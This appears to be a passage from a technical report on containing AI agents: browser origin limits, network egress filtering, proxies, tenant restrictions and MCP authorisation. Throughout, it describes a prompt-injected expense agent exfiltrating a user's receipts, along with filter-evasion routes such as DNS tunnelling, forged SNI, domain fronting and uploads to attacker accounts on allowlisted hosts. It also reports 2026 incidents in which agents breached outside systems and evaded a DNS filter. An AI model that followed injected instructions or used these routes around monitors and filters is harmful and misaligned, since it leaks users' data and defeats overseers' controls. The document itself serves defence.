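A page often contains frames from other companies, such as adverts or chat widgets, and the page's own allowlist does not apply to them. *Intent to Prototype*, a proposal by Maslen, a Microsoft engineer, would let the outer page require an allowlist for the content it embeds. The developer adds a `connectionAllowlist` attribute to the frame, and the browser loads the frame only if its content accepts the restriction.

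Content from another site can accept the outer page's allowlist by sending its own allowlist that is at least as strict, or by sending a header that permits the outer page to impose one. A frame that the page builds from text has no server to send headers, so the browser treats it as having accepted. Such frames would suit AI-generated code well, because the finance page could put each generated program in one with an even shorter allowlist than its own.

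Once the restriction applies, every frame and worker inside the embedded content inherits it, and the browser checks it again at each navigation. Nested content can only tighten the restriction. The chat widget could still receive Alice's receipts in a message, but it could no longer send them to a server not on the imposed list.

Chromium's code treats a frame's list as strict enough only if every entry also appears, character for character, in the list that the outer page requires. This test is far cruder than the solver that compares two Cedar policies. If the outer page permits `https://api.finance.example/v1/*` and the frame lists only `https://api.finance.example/v1/rates`, the test fails, although the frame's list is stricter. Such errors are safe because the test will not accept a looser list. Chromium's source code already contains parts of this mechanism, but Maslen's proposal gives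 no release date.

### Agent Origin Sets

The Connection-Allowlist header guards against code inside a page. An AI agent built into the browser poses a different problem because it works across pages. Google's Gemini-based agent for Chrome can read one site, click and type on another, and use accounts the user is already logged in to. The same-origin policy stops a hotel's script from reading Alice's webmail, but an agent that reads both the hotel's site and the webmail can carry text from one to the other. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, warns that an unrestricted agent, once compromised, could in effect bypass the isolation between sites.

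Parker, a member of Chrome's security team, describes a design that keeps two sets of origins for each session. The model may read content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. All other origins are off limits, so data can come only from readable origins and go only to writable ones.

If Alice asked this agent to file her hotel expenses, her webmail could be read-only and the finance site read-write. If the agent then opens the fake newsletter and follows the hidden instruction, it can't send the receipts to `collector.example`, which is in neither set. It can't forward them by email either, because read-only access to the webmail doesn't let it click "Send".

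The model that plans the agent's actions can propose a new origin but cannot add one. A separate "gating function" checks whether the origin is relevant to the task. It receives no untrusted web content, so text in the newsletter cannot influence it directly. Chrome adds the origin and starts the navigation only after the function approves it. The same check applies when a page initiates navigation to a new origin. A similar division into reading and writing applies to tool calls that bring in content from outside the web.

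Chrome applies a separate check to addresses that the model generates, restricting them to known, public ones, because the model could put Alice's receipts into the address of a page it requests. This check is a fixed rule that does not rely on a model, but Parker does not explain how Chrome determines which addresses are public.

If a page contains a frame, such as an advert, from an origin outside the readable set, Chrome does not pass the frame's content to the planning model. This protects other sites' data and removes a common place for attackers to hide instructions. The model also has no direct access to saved passwords.

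Chrome's code can enforce the sets strictly, but a model still has to judge which origins belong in them. In open-ended research, almost any site could pass as relevant, including one set up by an attacker. Once a site is in the readable set, the design also does not distinguish between kinds of data on it. Alice's webmail contains a letter from her doctor as well as her receipts, and a hijacked agent could type the letter's contents into any writable site.

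Google's first version, as Parker describes it, tracks only the read-writable set, because the team wanted to see how the restrictions affected people's tasks. Parker doesn't say whether the agent could then read any site or only the sites in that set. If it could read only those, it could also type on every site it could read, so the webmail would be writable and the agent could click "Send". In *Future Mode Part 2*, an article from Google's business browser team, Berschadski (2026) describes the limit in August 2026 only as confining the agent to relevant origins, so the article doesn't show whether Google had added the read-only set.

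### The User Alignment Critic

Limits on origins do not stop an agent from taking the wrong action on a permitted site. Chrome therefore uses another model, the User Alignment Critic, to check each action the planning model proposes before the browser carries it out. The critic can veto an action that doesn't serve the user's stated goal. The planning model then receives feedback and tries a different plan. After repeated failures, it can return control to the user.

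The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not the unfiltered page content. Conseca applies the same idea by keeping the user's emails from the model that writes the policy. If a hijacked planner proposes forwarding an email when the task is to file an expense claim, the critic can detect the mismatch without processing the text that caused it.

Parker acknowledges that the restriction leaves the critic with less context. Filing a claim for a hotel bill fits Alice's request whether the bill is real or fake, and a model that can't read the bill has little chance of telling the difference. Parker says only that web content cannot poison the critic "directly". The critic examines proposals from the planner, which has read that content, so an attacker who can make a harmful action look ordinary in its metadata might still get it approved. The critic is itself a Gemini model,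 so it may also make some of the same mistakes as the planner.

While the agent works, another classifier scans every page for planted instructions and blocks actions based on content it flags as an attack. Parker concedes that it cannot catch everything.

### When the user has to approve

Chrome also stops the agent and asks the user before opening a sensitive site, such as a bank or a medical service, or signing in to a site with a saved password. It recognises sensitive sites from a fixed list.

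The protection is weaker for purchases, payments, messages and other actions with consequences. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step. Software has to recognise when a button commits the user to something, and it will sometimes miss one. Berschadski makes the stronger claim that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. Parker's version is more believable, because so many different buttons on the web can spend money or send a message.

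Alice can follow the agent's steps in a work log and interrupt it at any time. Chrome's history also marks the pages the agent visited in the background, which would help her company reconstruct an incident. Both features help only if somebody checks them, and people give tasks to an agent largely so that they don't have to watch it.

Companies can add their own restrictions. According to Berschadski, an agent acting for an employee has no permission to open or export data that the employee may not. This keeps the agent from gaining new access but falls well short of least privilege, since Alice's agent could still read all of her mail.

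### Evidence that the agent's limits work

Google tests the system by generating malicious websites designed to divert the agent from its task. Security researchers wrote the first attacks, and language models produce variations on them. Parker's team prioritises attacks that could reach many people, such as those in adverts and social media posts, and attacks that cause lasting harm, such as theft of money or passwords. Google also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

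Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an attack success rate or cites an independent test. Dziemian and colleagues reported a competition result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that was for the model without Chrome's layers around it. A useful test would run the same attacks on Chrome's agent with the origin limits and the critic switched on and then off, to show outsiders how much each contributes.

The effect on legitimate work also needs measuring. Parker admits that the right balance is hard to find on the first attempt and expects to tune the gating functions to reduce friction. If Chrome blocks too many harmless sites, Google will be under pressure to allow more, which would give a hijacked agent more places to send data.

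## Limits enforced on the network

Chrome's checks apply only inside Chrome. Alice's expense agent might instead run as a program on a company server, where it can write and start scripts that open their own connections. The company can limit all of these connections with a filter between the server and the internet. This is called egress control, which means filtering the connections that leave a machine or network.

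Companies used egress control long before they had AI agents. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* explains that a firewall that keeps a hacked server from contacting an unlisted address also keeps a hijacked agent from doing so.

### One connection, step by step

Suppose the company runs Alice's agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the outside. The agent has followed the hidden instruction in the newsletter and is about to upload her receipts to `https://collector.example/upload`.

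The sandbox should give the agent only one route to the network. In the sandbox Anthropic built for its coding agent, Claude Code, programs can reach the internet only through a proxy, which makes connections on their behalf. The operating system applies this limit to the agent and any script it starts. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so a hijacked agent can't simply switch it off.

A program normally begins by looking up the numerical address for `collector.example` in the domain name system (DNS). It then opens a connection and starts a TLS handshake, which sets up the encryption that most websites use. The first message normally contains the host name in readable form, so that a machine hosting many websites can select the right one. The filter reads this field, called Server Name Indication (SNI), finds no match on the allowlist, drops the connection and writes a log entry.

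| Step | What the filter can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | the name and the machine asking for it | the page, or the data the program means to send |
| Connection | the numerical addresses and the port | which of the websites at that address the program wants |
| TLS handshake | the host name in the SNI field | the path `/upload`, the account and the receipts |
| Allowlist decision | whether the name matches an entry | who will receive the data at a permitted host |
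| Log entry | the time, the host name and the result | which email led the agent to try |

A DNS lookup can leak data before any connection opens. In DNS tunnelling, a script could ask for the address of `hotel-180-euros.collector.example`, and that name, with the data in it, would reach a name server that the attacker runs. In AWS's cloud, lookups through the standard resolver (the server that answers them) don't pass through the network firewall, so AWS recommends a separate DNS filter. That filter misses lookups sent to any other resolver, so the network firewall has to catch those. The DNS filter also can't stop a program that already knows the numerical address and skips the lookup.

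The SNI field can also be falsified, because the caller fills it in. A malicious script could write `wikipedia.org` there while connecting to the attacker's machine. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) acknowledges that such traffic could get past its firewall and suggests adding DNS filtering and rules on IP addresses. A false name is less likely to work with a proxy that does its own DNS lookup, because the proxy determines which address to connect to.

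Such a proxy can still miss domain fronting, in which the script connects to a permitted site on a large hosting network but names a different site on that network inside the encrypted request. If the hosting network allows this, it delivers the request to the second site. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, describes the problem as inherent to proxies for encrypted web traffic.

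The host name arrives only during the handshake, so a firewall that relies on it has to let the basic connection open first. AWS tells administrators not to choose the stricter setting that drops the opening packet, because the firewall would then never receive the name. The attacker can therefore see that a machine at the company's address tried to connect, but doesn't get any receipts.

### AWS AgentCore behind a firewall

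Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS service that runs agents and gives them tools, including a web browser and an environment for running code. AWS describes how to use its Network Firewall to limit the browser to approved sites.

The browser runs in a private part of the company's cloud network and has no public address. Its requests go first to a gateway, which replaces the browser's private address with its own, and then to the firewall. If the name in the SNI field matches the allowlist, the firewall forwards the request to the internet. Replies must also pass through the firewall, which requires a separate routing rule that an administrator could easily forget.

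This order makes the log less useful because the gateway has already replaced the browser's address, so the firewall can't use it to tell one agent's browser from another's. AWS's more general design in *Prevent data exfiltration* keeps the original address by putting the firewall before the gateway. A company that wants to trace a blocked request to a particular agent should put the firewall first.

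AWS's sample allowlist of six entries includes `.amazonaws.com`, where the leading dot covers all subdomains. An agent may need this entry to call AWS services, but AWS warns that it also permits access to public storage and other endpoints that AWS customers host. An attacker can open an AWS account, so this entry would allow a hijacked agent to send data to the attacker's storage.

Allowlists also tend to grow because websites load parts of their pages from other domains. AWS's documentation site needs files from `awsstatic.com` and `cloudfront.net`, and AWS suggests adding such domains if permitted pages don't display properly. But any AWS customer can use the delivery network behind `cloudfront.net`, so it would be safer to list the exact host a page needs than the whole domain.

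When several cloud networks share one firewall, its domain rules by default cover only traffic from the network where the firewall is installed. Traffic from the others skips the domain check until an administrator adds their address ranges to a setting called `HOME_NET`. An administrator who missed this step might not notice, because the permitted sites would all still load.

A test of these limits has to include sites that should be blocked. AWS's test script opens two permitted sites and two unlisted ones and checks that only the permitted ones load. The script doesn't test a forged SNI name or data leaked through a DNS lookup, and AWS reports no attack success rate for the design.

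### Microsoft's single profile for all agents

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents that work with a company's files and services. Microsoft warns that, by default, traffic from these agents' custom connectors goes straight to the internet without network controls. An administrator can instead send it through Global Secure Access, Microsoft's proxy service.

Microsoft's *Configure Global Secure Access, the Secure Web and AI Gateway for agents* describes a service that checks each request against the company's policies. The service can filter by type of website or by address, block known malicious sites, and restrict file uploads and downloads. It refuses any request that breaks a rule and logs the refusal.

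For Copilot Studio agents, all of these rules come from one "baseline profile", which applies to the company's whole tenant (its account in Microsoft's cloud). Microsoft presents this as a way to keep controls consistent. However, it falls well short of least privilege, because the company can't give Alice's expense agent a shorter list than the marketing department's research agent. If the research agent needs a file-sharing site, the expense agent can reach it too.

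Setting up the profile takes several steps, and completing only some of them can leave agents with no protection. According to Microsoft, agents' traffic passes through the service unfiltered until an administrator links a filtering policy to the baseline profile. Custom connectors that existed before an organisation turned on forwarding also keep their old route until somebody edits and saves them.

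Even a complete set-up doesn't cover every connection. According to Microsoft, the controls don't support Bing searches, requests to language models, child agents or the Computer Use tool, which lets an agent operate a computer. Many ready-made connectors aren't covered either. An agent that can't reach a site through a filtered connector might therefore reach it through an unfiltered tool, so the administrator should turn off any such tool that the agent doesn't need.

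An agent may not be able to tell that a policy blocked its request. Microsoft's service returns "403 Forbidden" for some blocked requests and "502 Bad Gateway", which normally means a server has failed, for others. Microsoft calls this a known issue. An agent that receives a 502 might reasonably try again or look for another route.

Microsoft handles agents on employees' own computers differently. *How to manage the Internet Access profile* (2026), from Daily.Entra.News, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes a setting called Agentic Acquire that captures all web traffic from local agents such as Claude Code's command-line version. The setting works only on Windows and Mac. Administrators can also write rules that apply only to agent traffic, though this feature is still in preview (Daily.Entra.News, *Configure Custom Headers*). If the service doesn't recognise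 that traffic comes from an agent, it treats the traffic as the user's, so an unfamiliar agent would get the user's permissions instead of its own narrower ones.

Microsoft is also replacing its web filter, and the old and new versions combine rules differently. The new version uses only the first applicable profile that contains one of its policies, while the old one checks all applicable profiles. When both are active, a site is blocked if either version blocks it. Daily.Entra.News' *Web filtering in Global Secure Access (V2)* (2026) gives an example in which a new rule against sports sites blocks `espn.com`, although an old rule in a higher-priority profile allows it. Administrators who copy their policies across one by one could therefore get different results, so they need to test both permitted and blocked sites.

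### Network settings in coding agents

Coding agents need the network more than Alice's agent does. They download software packages, read documentation and send code to hosting sites. They also run commands that nobody has reviewed. Their makers include network limits in the sandbox.

OpenAI's Codex is a coding agent that can run in OpenAI's cloud or on a developer's computer. In the cloud, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a developer can turn internet access on or off for each environment. If access is on, the developer can start from an empty allowlist, choose a preset list of sites that supply software packages, or allow all sites. On a developer's computer, the standard sandbox mode blocks network access unless the developer enables it, and a proxy can then apply rules for each domain.

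Software developer Simon Willison calls the cloud version's approach sensible because access is off by default. He illustrates why the setting matters with an example in which the agent runs a script that immediately sends the developer's latest code change to an outsider.

According to Anthropic, when a command in Claude Code tries to contact a domain outside the sandbox's limits, the operating system blocks it and Claude Code asks the user whether to refuse, allow it once or allow it permanently. This avoids having to predict every destination, but as with human review in Progent, a busy developer may not recognise a bad one.

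Docker's *Policies* describes two presets for its agent sandboxes. "Locked Down" permits nothing until the user adds a rule, while "Balanced" already permits model providers, package managers, code hosts and container registries. Outsiders can have their own accounts on the code hosts that "Balanced" permits.

Codex can also restrict requests to methods that only read, such as GET. A hijacked agent then can't upload a file to a permitted site using the ordinary methods. It can still send data out by including it in the address of a page it requests, so the restriction is more useful against unwanted changes than against leaks.

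The proxy can enforce such a rule only if it can read the request. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that Codex turns off SOCKS5, a general method of relaying connections, in its read-only mode because the proxy can't read the traffic inside the encrypted tunnel. Enforcing the rule consistently therefore cuts off tools that depend on SOCKS5.

A sandbox also has to block local routes around the proxy. Programs on the same machine can exchange data through Unix sockets, which don't use the network. If a sandboxed script can use one to reach a program outside the sandbox, it may be able to get that program to make a network connection for it. On Linux, the component that blocks these sockets for Claude Code is optional, according to Anthropic, so a developer who wants a strict network limit should install it.

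### A host name does not identify an account

The main weakness of a domain allowlist is that a host name identifies the company that runs a service, but not the customer whose account receives the data. A careful administrator can reduce forged names and unfiltered routes, but this weakness remains even when every part works correctly.

Suppose Alice's company keeps scanned receipts on a file-sharing site, `files.example`, and has put it on her agent's allowlist. The attacker opens an account there and writes a new newsletter. In its hidden text, the attacker replaces the reference to `collector.example` with an instruction to upload Alice's receipts to `files.example`, and supplies an access token for the new account.

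The lookup and the SNI field contain the same name, which is on the allowlist, so the firewall forwards the request. The log shows an ordinary upload to a site the agent uses every day, but the receipts arrive in the attacker's folder.

Anthropic and Docker both give this kind of warning about `github.com`, where outsiders can also publish content. The best protection is to leave such sites off the list when the agent doesn't need them. Alice's agent can do its job with the mailbox, the finance server and the travel firm's agent, so the company could store receipts on the finance server and remove `files.example`. A coding agent that has to send code to GitHub needs another solution.

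#### Rules on paths

A narrower rule could permit `files.example/acme/*`, where `acme` is the company's folder, and refuse every other path on the site. The *Agentic Workflow Firewall* from GitHub Next, GitHub's research team, supports such rules. AWS also has a proxy in preview that can filter by path and method.

Path rules work only if the service puts the account in the path. Many services use one upload address for all customers and identify the account by the access token, so the attacker's upload has the same path as the company's own. Someone also has to update the rules when the service changes its addresses. The path is encrypted, so the filter has to decrypt the traffic to read it.

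#### Traffic inspection

The proxy decrypts the traffic through TLS inspection. It presents the agent with its own certificate for `files.example`, which the agent's machine accepts because the company has configured the machine to trust the proxy's certificates. The proxy then reads the request, applies its rules and re-encrypts the request before sending it to the real site.

With inspection, the company can search uploads for patterns such as card numbers or passwords, as AWS suggests. Microsoft's *Tutorial* lists threat detection and more detailed web filtering among the benefits of inspection. Microsoft's newer plans take a similar approach. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) reports that controls on agents have to examine the information exchanged as well as the destination.

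Inspecting encrypted traffic has considerable drawbacks. The company has to install the proxy's certificate wherever an agent runs, and programs that accept only the site's own certificate will stop working. The proxy also handles passwords and private files in readable form, so a break-in there would be worse than one at a filter that reads only host names. A hijacked agent can evade a search for patterns by scrambling the data before uploading it.

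Reading the contents may not show who owns the destination account either, because Alice's receipts look the same whether they are going to the company's folder or the attacker's. The inspector has to identify the account, for instance from the access token, which requires specific rules for each service.

#### Restriction to the company's own accounts

Some services can do this check themselves if the company tells them which accounts to accept. The company's proxy adds a header to each request, containing the company's account number at that service. The service reads the header and refuses access to any other account, even if the request includes a valid token for it.

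Daily.Entra.News' *How to configure custom HTTP headers in Global Secure Access* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's instructions for services including Dropbox, Slack, GitHub and Google Workspace. Dropbox uses the header `X-Dropbox-allowed-Team-Ids`. The proxy adds the header after the request leaves the user's device, so neither Alice nor her agent can remove it. If `files.example` supported such a header, it would refuse the upload to the attacker's account.

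Having the proxy add a header is the most direct solution to the problem, but it works only with services that support one. The services use different headers, and a small file-sharing site may have none. The proxy also has to decrypt the traffic to add the header, so the company takes on the drawbacks of inspection.

Broadcom's *Controlling Office 365 access using tenant restrictions on Edge SWG (ProxySG)* warns that the method can't control publicly shared resources, because nobody has to log in to use them. Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* lists protection against anonymous access for Forms, SharePoint Online, OneDrive and Teams, which addresses at least part of this problem for Microsoft's own services. Tenant restrictions also don't stop an agent from uploading a file to the company's own account and then sharing it with an outsider.

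A company probably can't use these headers for Copilot Studio agents. Microsoft tells companies to assign the headers through Conditional Access, its system of rules about who may connect and when, but Copilot Studio agents don't support security profiles assigned that way. The headers should be easier to apply to an agent on Alice's own computer.

AWS offers a similar restriction for its own storage service, S3. The company sends its S3 traffic through a private connection inside AWS's network and attaches a policy that blocks access to any bucket outside its organisation. AWS publishes the full policy, which needs only one condition, based on which organisation owns the bucket. AWS enforces the condition, so the company doesn't need to decrypt the traffic. But if `.amazonaws.com` is still on the firewall's allowlist, a hijacked agent may be able to reach an outside bucket over the internet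 instead.

#### Credentials held by the proxy

The company can also keep the real access tokens out of the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the web version of Claude Code does this for GitHub. Git, the program that sends and receives code, has only a limited credential inside the sandbox, which it presents to a proxy. The proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the agent is sending code to the permitted branch of the project. It then attaches the real token and passes the request to GitHub.

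For Alice's agent, the proxy would attach the company's token to each upload to `files.example`, so the receipts would go to the company's account. The proxy would have to remove any token the agent supplies, because otherwise the agent could use the one from the newsletter. It would also have to refuse upload links that contain their own authorisation, since these work without a separate token.

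Unlike the other methods, this one keeps the real token away from the agent, so the agent can't leak it. But someone has to write and maintain a proxy that understands each service. The proxy is also a valuable target because it holds all the tokens, and it could become a confused deputy if it attached them to any request the agent made. Anthropic's check on the branch is meant to prevent that misuse.

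### Incidents at AI laboratories in 2026

The companies that build the most capable models have had trouble containing their own agents. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* links the new controls Microsoft announced in October to a growing number of incidents in which agents behaved in unintended ways. In three cases from 2026, agents reached systems outside the laboratory.

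In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests, and it then halted external cyber evaluations. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a DNS filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped the training run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools.

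## How an agent obtains permission to use a tool server

A network filter can block Alice's agent from reaching unlisted servers, but it can't identify the agent's owner to the finance server or specify what the agent may do there. Tool servers usually determine both through the authorisation scheme of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI applications to tool servers. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and developers now download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

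The Model Context Protocol (MCP) bases its permission scheme on OAuth, the standard that lets a user or organisation grant software limited access to a service without sharing a password. The newest revision of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, covers permissions in *Authorization* (2026), which uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

The scheme involves three programs. The finance server offers the tools. The client is the part of Alice's agent that sends requests and stores the credentials, so the language model can choose a tool call without seeing them. The authorisation server logs Alice in, asks for her consent and issues access tokens. Suppose her company runs it at `login.acme.example`.

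### From the first refusal to the login page

The client begins by sending the finance server a request with no token. The server refuses:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="claims:write",
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.finance.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The reply includes the scope that the request needs. A scope is a named kind of permission, such as reading claims or filing them. The reply also gives the address of a document that describes the finance server and lists at least one authorisation server. The client picks an authorisation server from the list and downloads a description of it.

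Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to check that the name in this description is identical to the name it used to build the download address. A description from `attacker.example` that claims to belong to `honest.example` therefore fails the check.

These steps protect the finance server from unknown callers much better than they protect Alice from unknown servers. Each tool server names its own authorisation server. A malicious tool server can therefore name one the attacker runs, and it can also accept requests without a token. If the newsletter sends Alice's agent to a tool server at `collector.example`, nothing in MCP's authorisation scheme blocks the upload. The company's authorisation server can prevent the upload only if the company's agents refuse to use any tool server that relies on a different authorisation server.

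### Which program is asking

The authorisation server needs to know which program wants access. If the company registered the expense agent in advance, the client uses that registration. Otherwise, the method that Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) prefers is a Client ID Metadata Document, a short file that the agent's developer publishes on the web. The file's address serves as the client's ID:

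```
{
  "client_id": "https://expenses.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Expense Agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://localhost:3000/callback"]
}
```

The last line lists the callback addresses, where the authorisation server may send the result of Alice's login. The authorisation server downloads the file, checks that the ID inside matches the file's address exactly, and refuses any callback address that isn't on the list.

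This check stops a stranger's program from posing as Expense Agent and receiving the result at the stranger's own address. The stranger could still publish a similar file under another domain and call that program "Expense Agent" too. The authorisation server can prevent this by accepting files only from domains the company trusts, which amounts to an allowlist of client programs.

The check is weaker when the agent runs on Alice's computer and its callback is `localhost`, meaning that same computer. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced these files describes how a malicious program there could present the genuine agent's ID, listen on the same port and receive the result. The authorisation server would download the correct file, and Alice would see the correct name. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the consent page to show the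 callback's host name and recommends an extra warning for clients that use only `localhost`. But the page would show `localhost` for both programs, so Alice could not tell them apart.

An older method, dynamic client registration, lets a program register itself by sending a request to the authorisation server. The July revision deprecates this method but keeps it for authorisation servers that can't read the files. It also forbids clients from reusing registered credentials with a different authorisation server. Otherwise, a tool server could switch to an authorisation server run by an attacker, which could then collect the client's old credentials.

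### Consent and the stolen code

The client now opens Alice's browser at the login page. The request includes the client's ID, the callback, the scope and a `resource` parameter with the finance server's address. Alice logs in and sees a page where she can allow Expense Agent to file claims for her. If she agrees, the authorisation server sends her browser to the callback with a one-time code, and the client exchanges the code for a token.

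Because the code passes through the browser, another program might intercept it. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) is the defence against a stolen code. Before opening the browser, the client generates a long random string *v*, called the verifier, and includes only a hash of it in the login request:

*c* = BASE64URL(SHA-256(*v*))

When the client redeems the code, it sends *v* directly to the authorisation server over an encrypted connection. The server hashes *v* and issues a token only if the result equals *c*. A thief who has both the code and *c* still can't get a token, because nobody can feasibly work out *v* from *c*. Clients must refuse to continue if the authorisation server's description doesn't list support for PKCE.

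PKCE proves that whoever redeems the code also started the login. If an attacker starts a login and tricks Alice into completing it, the attacker already has the code verifier *v*, so only the checks on the client's ID and callback can help.

The July revision adds a defence for agents that deal with several authorisation servers, one of which might be malicious. In a "mix-up attack", the malicious server gets the client to send it a code that the company's honest server issued. To prevent this, the client records which server it chose, and the honest server puts its own name in a field called `iss` when it returns the code. If the two names differ, the client must not redeem the code.

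Authorisation servers "should" include `iss`, but they are not required to. If a server neither sends the field nor advertises support for it, the client continues without the check. The Model Context Protocol's developers expect to make the field compulsory in a later revision.

### What the token contains

MCP leaves the token's format to the authorisation server. A common choice is a signed record, which for Alice's agent might contain these fields:

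| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `https://login.acme.example` | the authorisation server that issued the token |
| `sub` | `alice` | the person who gave consent |
| `client_id` | `https://expenses.example/client.json` | the program that received consent |
| `aud` | `https://mcp.finance.example` | the audience, meaning the server that should accept the token |
| `scope` | `claims:write` | the kind of action the token permits |
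| `exp` | 10:15 today | the time the token expires |

The client attaches the token to every request. The finance server checks the token's signature, expiry time, audience and scope before it files anything.

The audience check stops an attacker from replaying a token at another server. Suppose Alice's agent also uses a currency converter at `rates.example`, whose owner is dishonest. The owner lists the company's authorisation server as the converter's own, so the client requests a token there and sends it to the converter. The owner then tries the token at the finance server. But the client had to put `rates.example` in the `resource` parameter, so the token's audience is `rates.example`, and the finance server must reject it. The June 2025 changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) gives this kind of attack as the reason for requiring the parameter.

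The defence depends on how the authorisation server handles the `resource` parameter. Clients must send it whether or not the authorisation server supports it, but an authorisation server that ignores it may issue tokens without an audience. The finance server then needs some other proof that the token was meant for it. A strict authorisation server would give more protection by refusing to issue a token for `rates.example`, a server it doesn't know.

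A tool server also must not forward a user's token to a third party. If the finance server uses a bank's service to pay Alice's claims, it must obtain a separate token from the bank's authorisation server. If it forwarded Alice's token instead, a dishonest bank employee, or somebody who had broken into the bank's systems, could use it to file claims in her name.

A tool server that relays requests to an outside service can also become a confused deputy. It often uses a single client ID at the outside service for all its users. If the service has stored a user's earlier approval of that ID, it might skip the consent page when an attacker's program connects through the same tool server. The tool server must therefore ask the user to approve each dynamically registered client before forwarding the login.

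None of these rules helps if someone steals Alice's token and uses it at the finance server, because MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The specification recommends short lifetimes to limit the damage, but a thief can still file many claims with a token that lasts ten minutes.

### A request for wider scope

Later that morning, the agent tries to cancel a duplicate claim, which its token doesn't permit. The finance server returns status 403 with the error `insufficient_scope` and the required scope, `claims:delete`. The client sends Alice back to the consent page to request this scope along with the one it already has. If she agrees, the client receives a new token for both scopes and retries the cancellation.

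This step-by-step approach follows least privilege, but the first request can still be broad. If the server's initial refusal doesn't specify a scope, the client should request every scope listed in the server's document. That list is supposed to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, though nothing in the protocol checks this.

Permissions also accumulate, because each new request includes the old scopes and no step removes those the agent no longer needs. A hijacked agent can trigger the consent page just by attempting an action. Alice would then see a genuine page from her company's own server and may well approve the request without much thought.

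A server may require different scopes depending on the details of a call. To enforce the rule that Alice must approve claims over €500, the company could have the finance server require a scope called `claims:large` for them. But Alice would be approving the scope rather than the particular claim, so the agent could file other large claims without asking her again until the token expired. If the company wants her to approve each large claim, it has to build that step itself.

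### How authorisation changed between revisions

MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer, and its developers added authorisation in stages. The table draws on the project's changelogs, including *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) and the November 2025 list (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and on the history of early revisions in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

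| Revision | Changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | no authentication requirements for remote servers |
| 26 March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE for authorisation over HTTP; dynamic registration recommended |
| 18 June 2025 | a document that names the authorisation server; `resource` parameter and audience check required |
| 25 November 2025 | discovery through the login standard OpenID Connect; consent to wider scope in steps; client metadata documents recommended, dynamic registration optional |
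| 28 July 2026 | check of `iss`; stored client credentials tied to one authorisation server; dynamic registration deprecated |

The June 2025 revision made the largest structural change. The March version put the login endpoints on the tool server's own domain (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The June version lets a tool server point to an authorisation server elsewhere, so Alice's company can use one login system for many tools. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, a post for the Agentic AI Foundation, Dissanayaka (2026) describes the July 2026 changes as fixes for audience confusion and confused-deputy failures.

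### What remains optional, and what local servers do

Authorisation as a whole is still optional in MCP, so a developer can comply with the protocol while running a tool server on the open internet with no login.

Many tool servers run on the same computer as the agent's program, which starts them and exchanges text with them through standard input and output rather than over the network. This arrangement is called stdio. Stdio servers take their credentials from the environment, typically from a variable that contains an API key, and should not follow the OAuth flow.

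*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains that a local server runs under the user's own identity and inherits the user's files and environment. If Alice's finance tools worked this way, she would never see a consent page, and the key might have no expiry date. A script that the agent started under her account might also read the key, unless a sandbox prevented this. Local servers are safe from strangers on the internet but offer little protection against a hijacked agent.

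### How many public servers require authorisation

In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the security company Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 MCP servers on the public internet with no authorisation. That count alone doesn't show what share of servers lacked authorisation. The number of known servers has since grown quickly, partly because companies began looking for them. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 services on 28 April 2026, four days after its scans began, and more than 21,000 by 6 May.

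Zhou and colleagues provide the best estimate of the share of MCP servers that lack authentication. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two security search engines, sent each an opening MCP message, and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers reviewed 100 of these by hand and found one false positive. Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% used a fixed token or API key.

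Most of the open servers the team examined were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, so the 40.55% figure overstates the immediate harm. But one let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records. The search engines miss servers behind company firewalls, and those servers may be better or worse protected.

Zhou and colleagues then tested how well servers carried out the OAuth checks. Their method required dynamic registration, which 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers offered. After they removed duplicates, broken servers and servers with strict company access controls, 119 remained. Every one had at least one flaw:

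| Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|
| registers any callback address for an anonymous caller | 114 |
| lets the client omit or weaken PKCE | 81 |
| does not show the callback address on the consent page | 72 |
| accepts a callback that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| accepts the same code twice | 6 |

The selection of servers explains part of this result. The team chose servers that offered open registration, which almost by definition means accepting any callback from anyone. The failures in PKCE and on the consent page are harder to excuse, and 102 of the 119 servers had at least one of the two.

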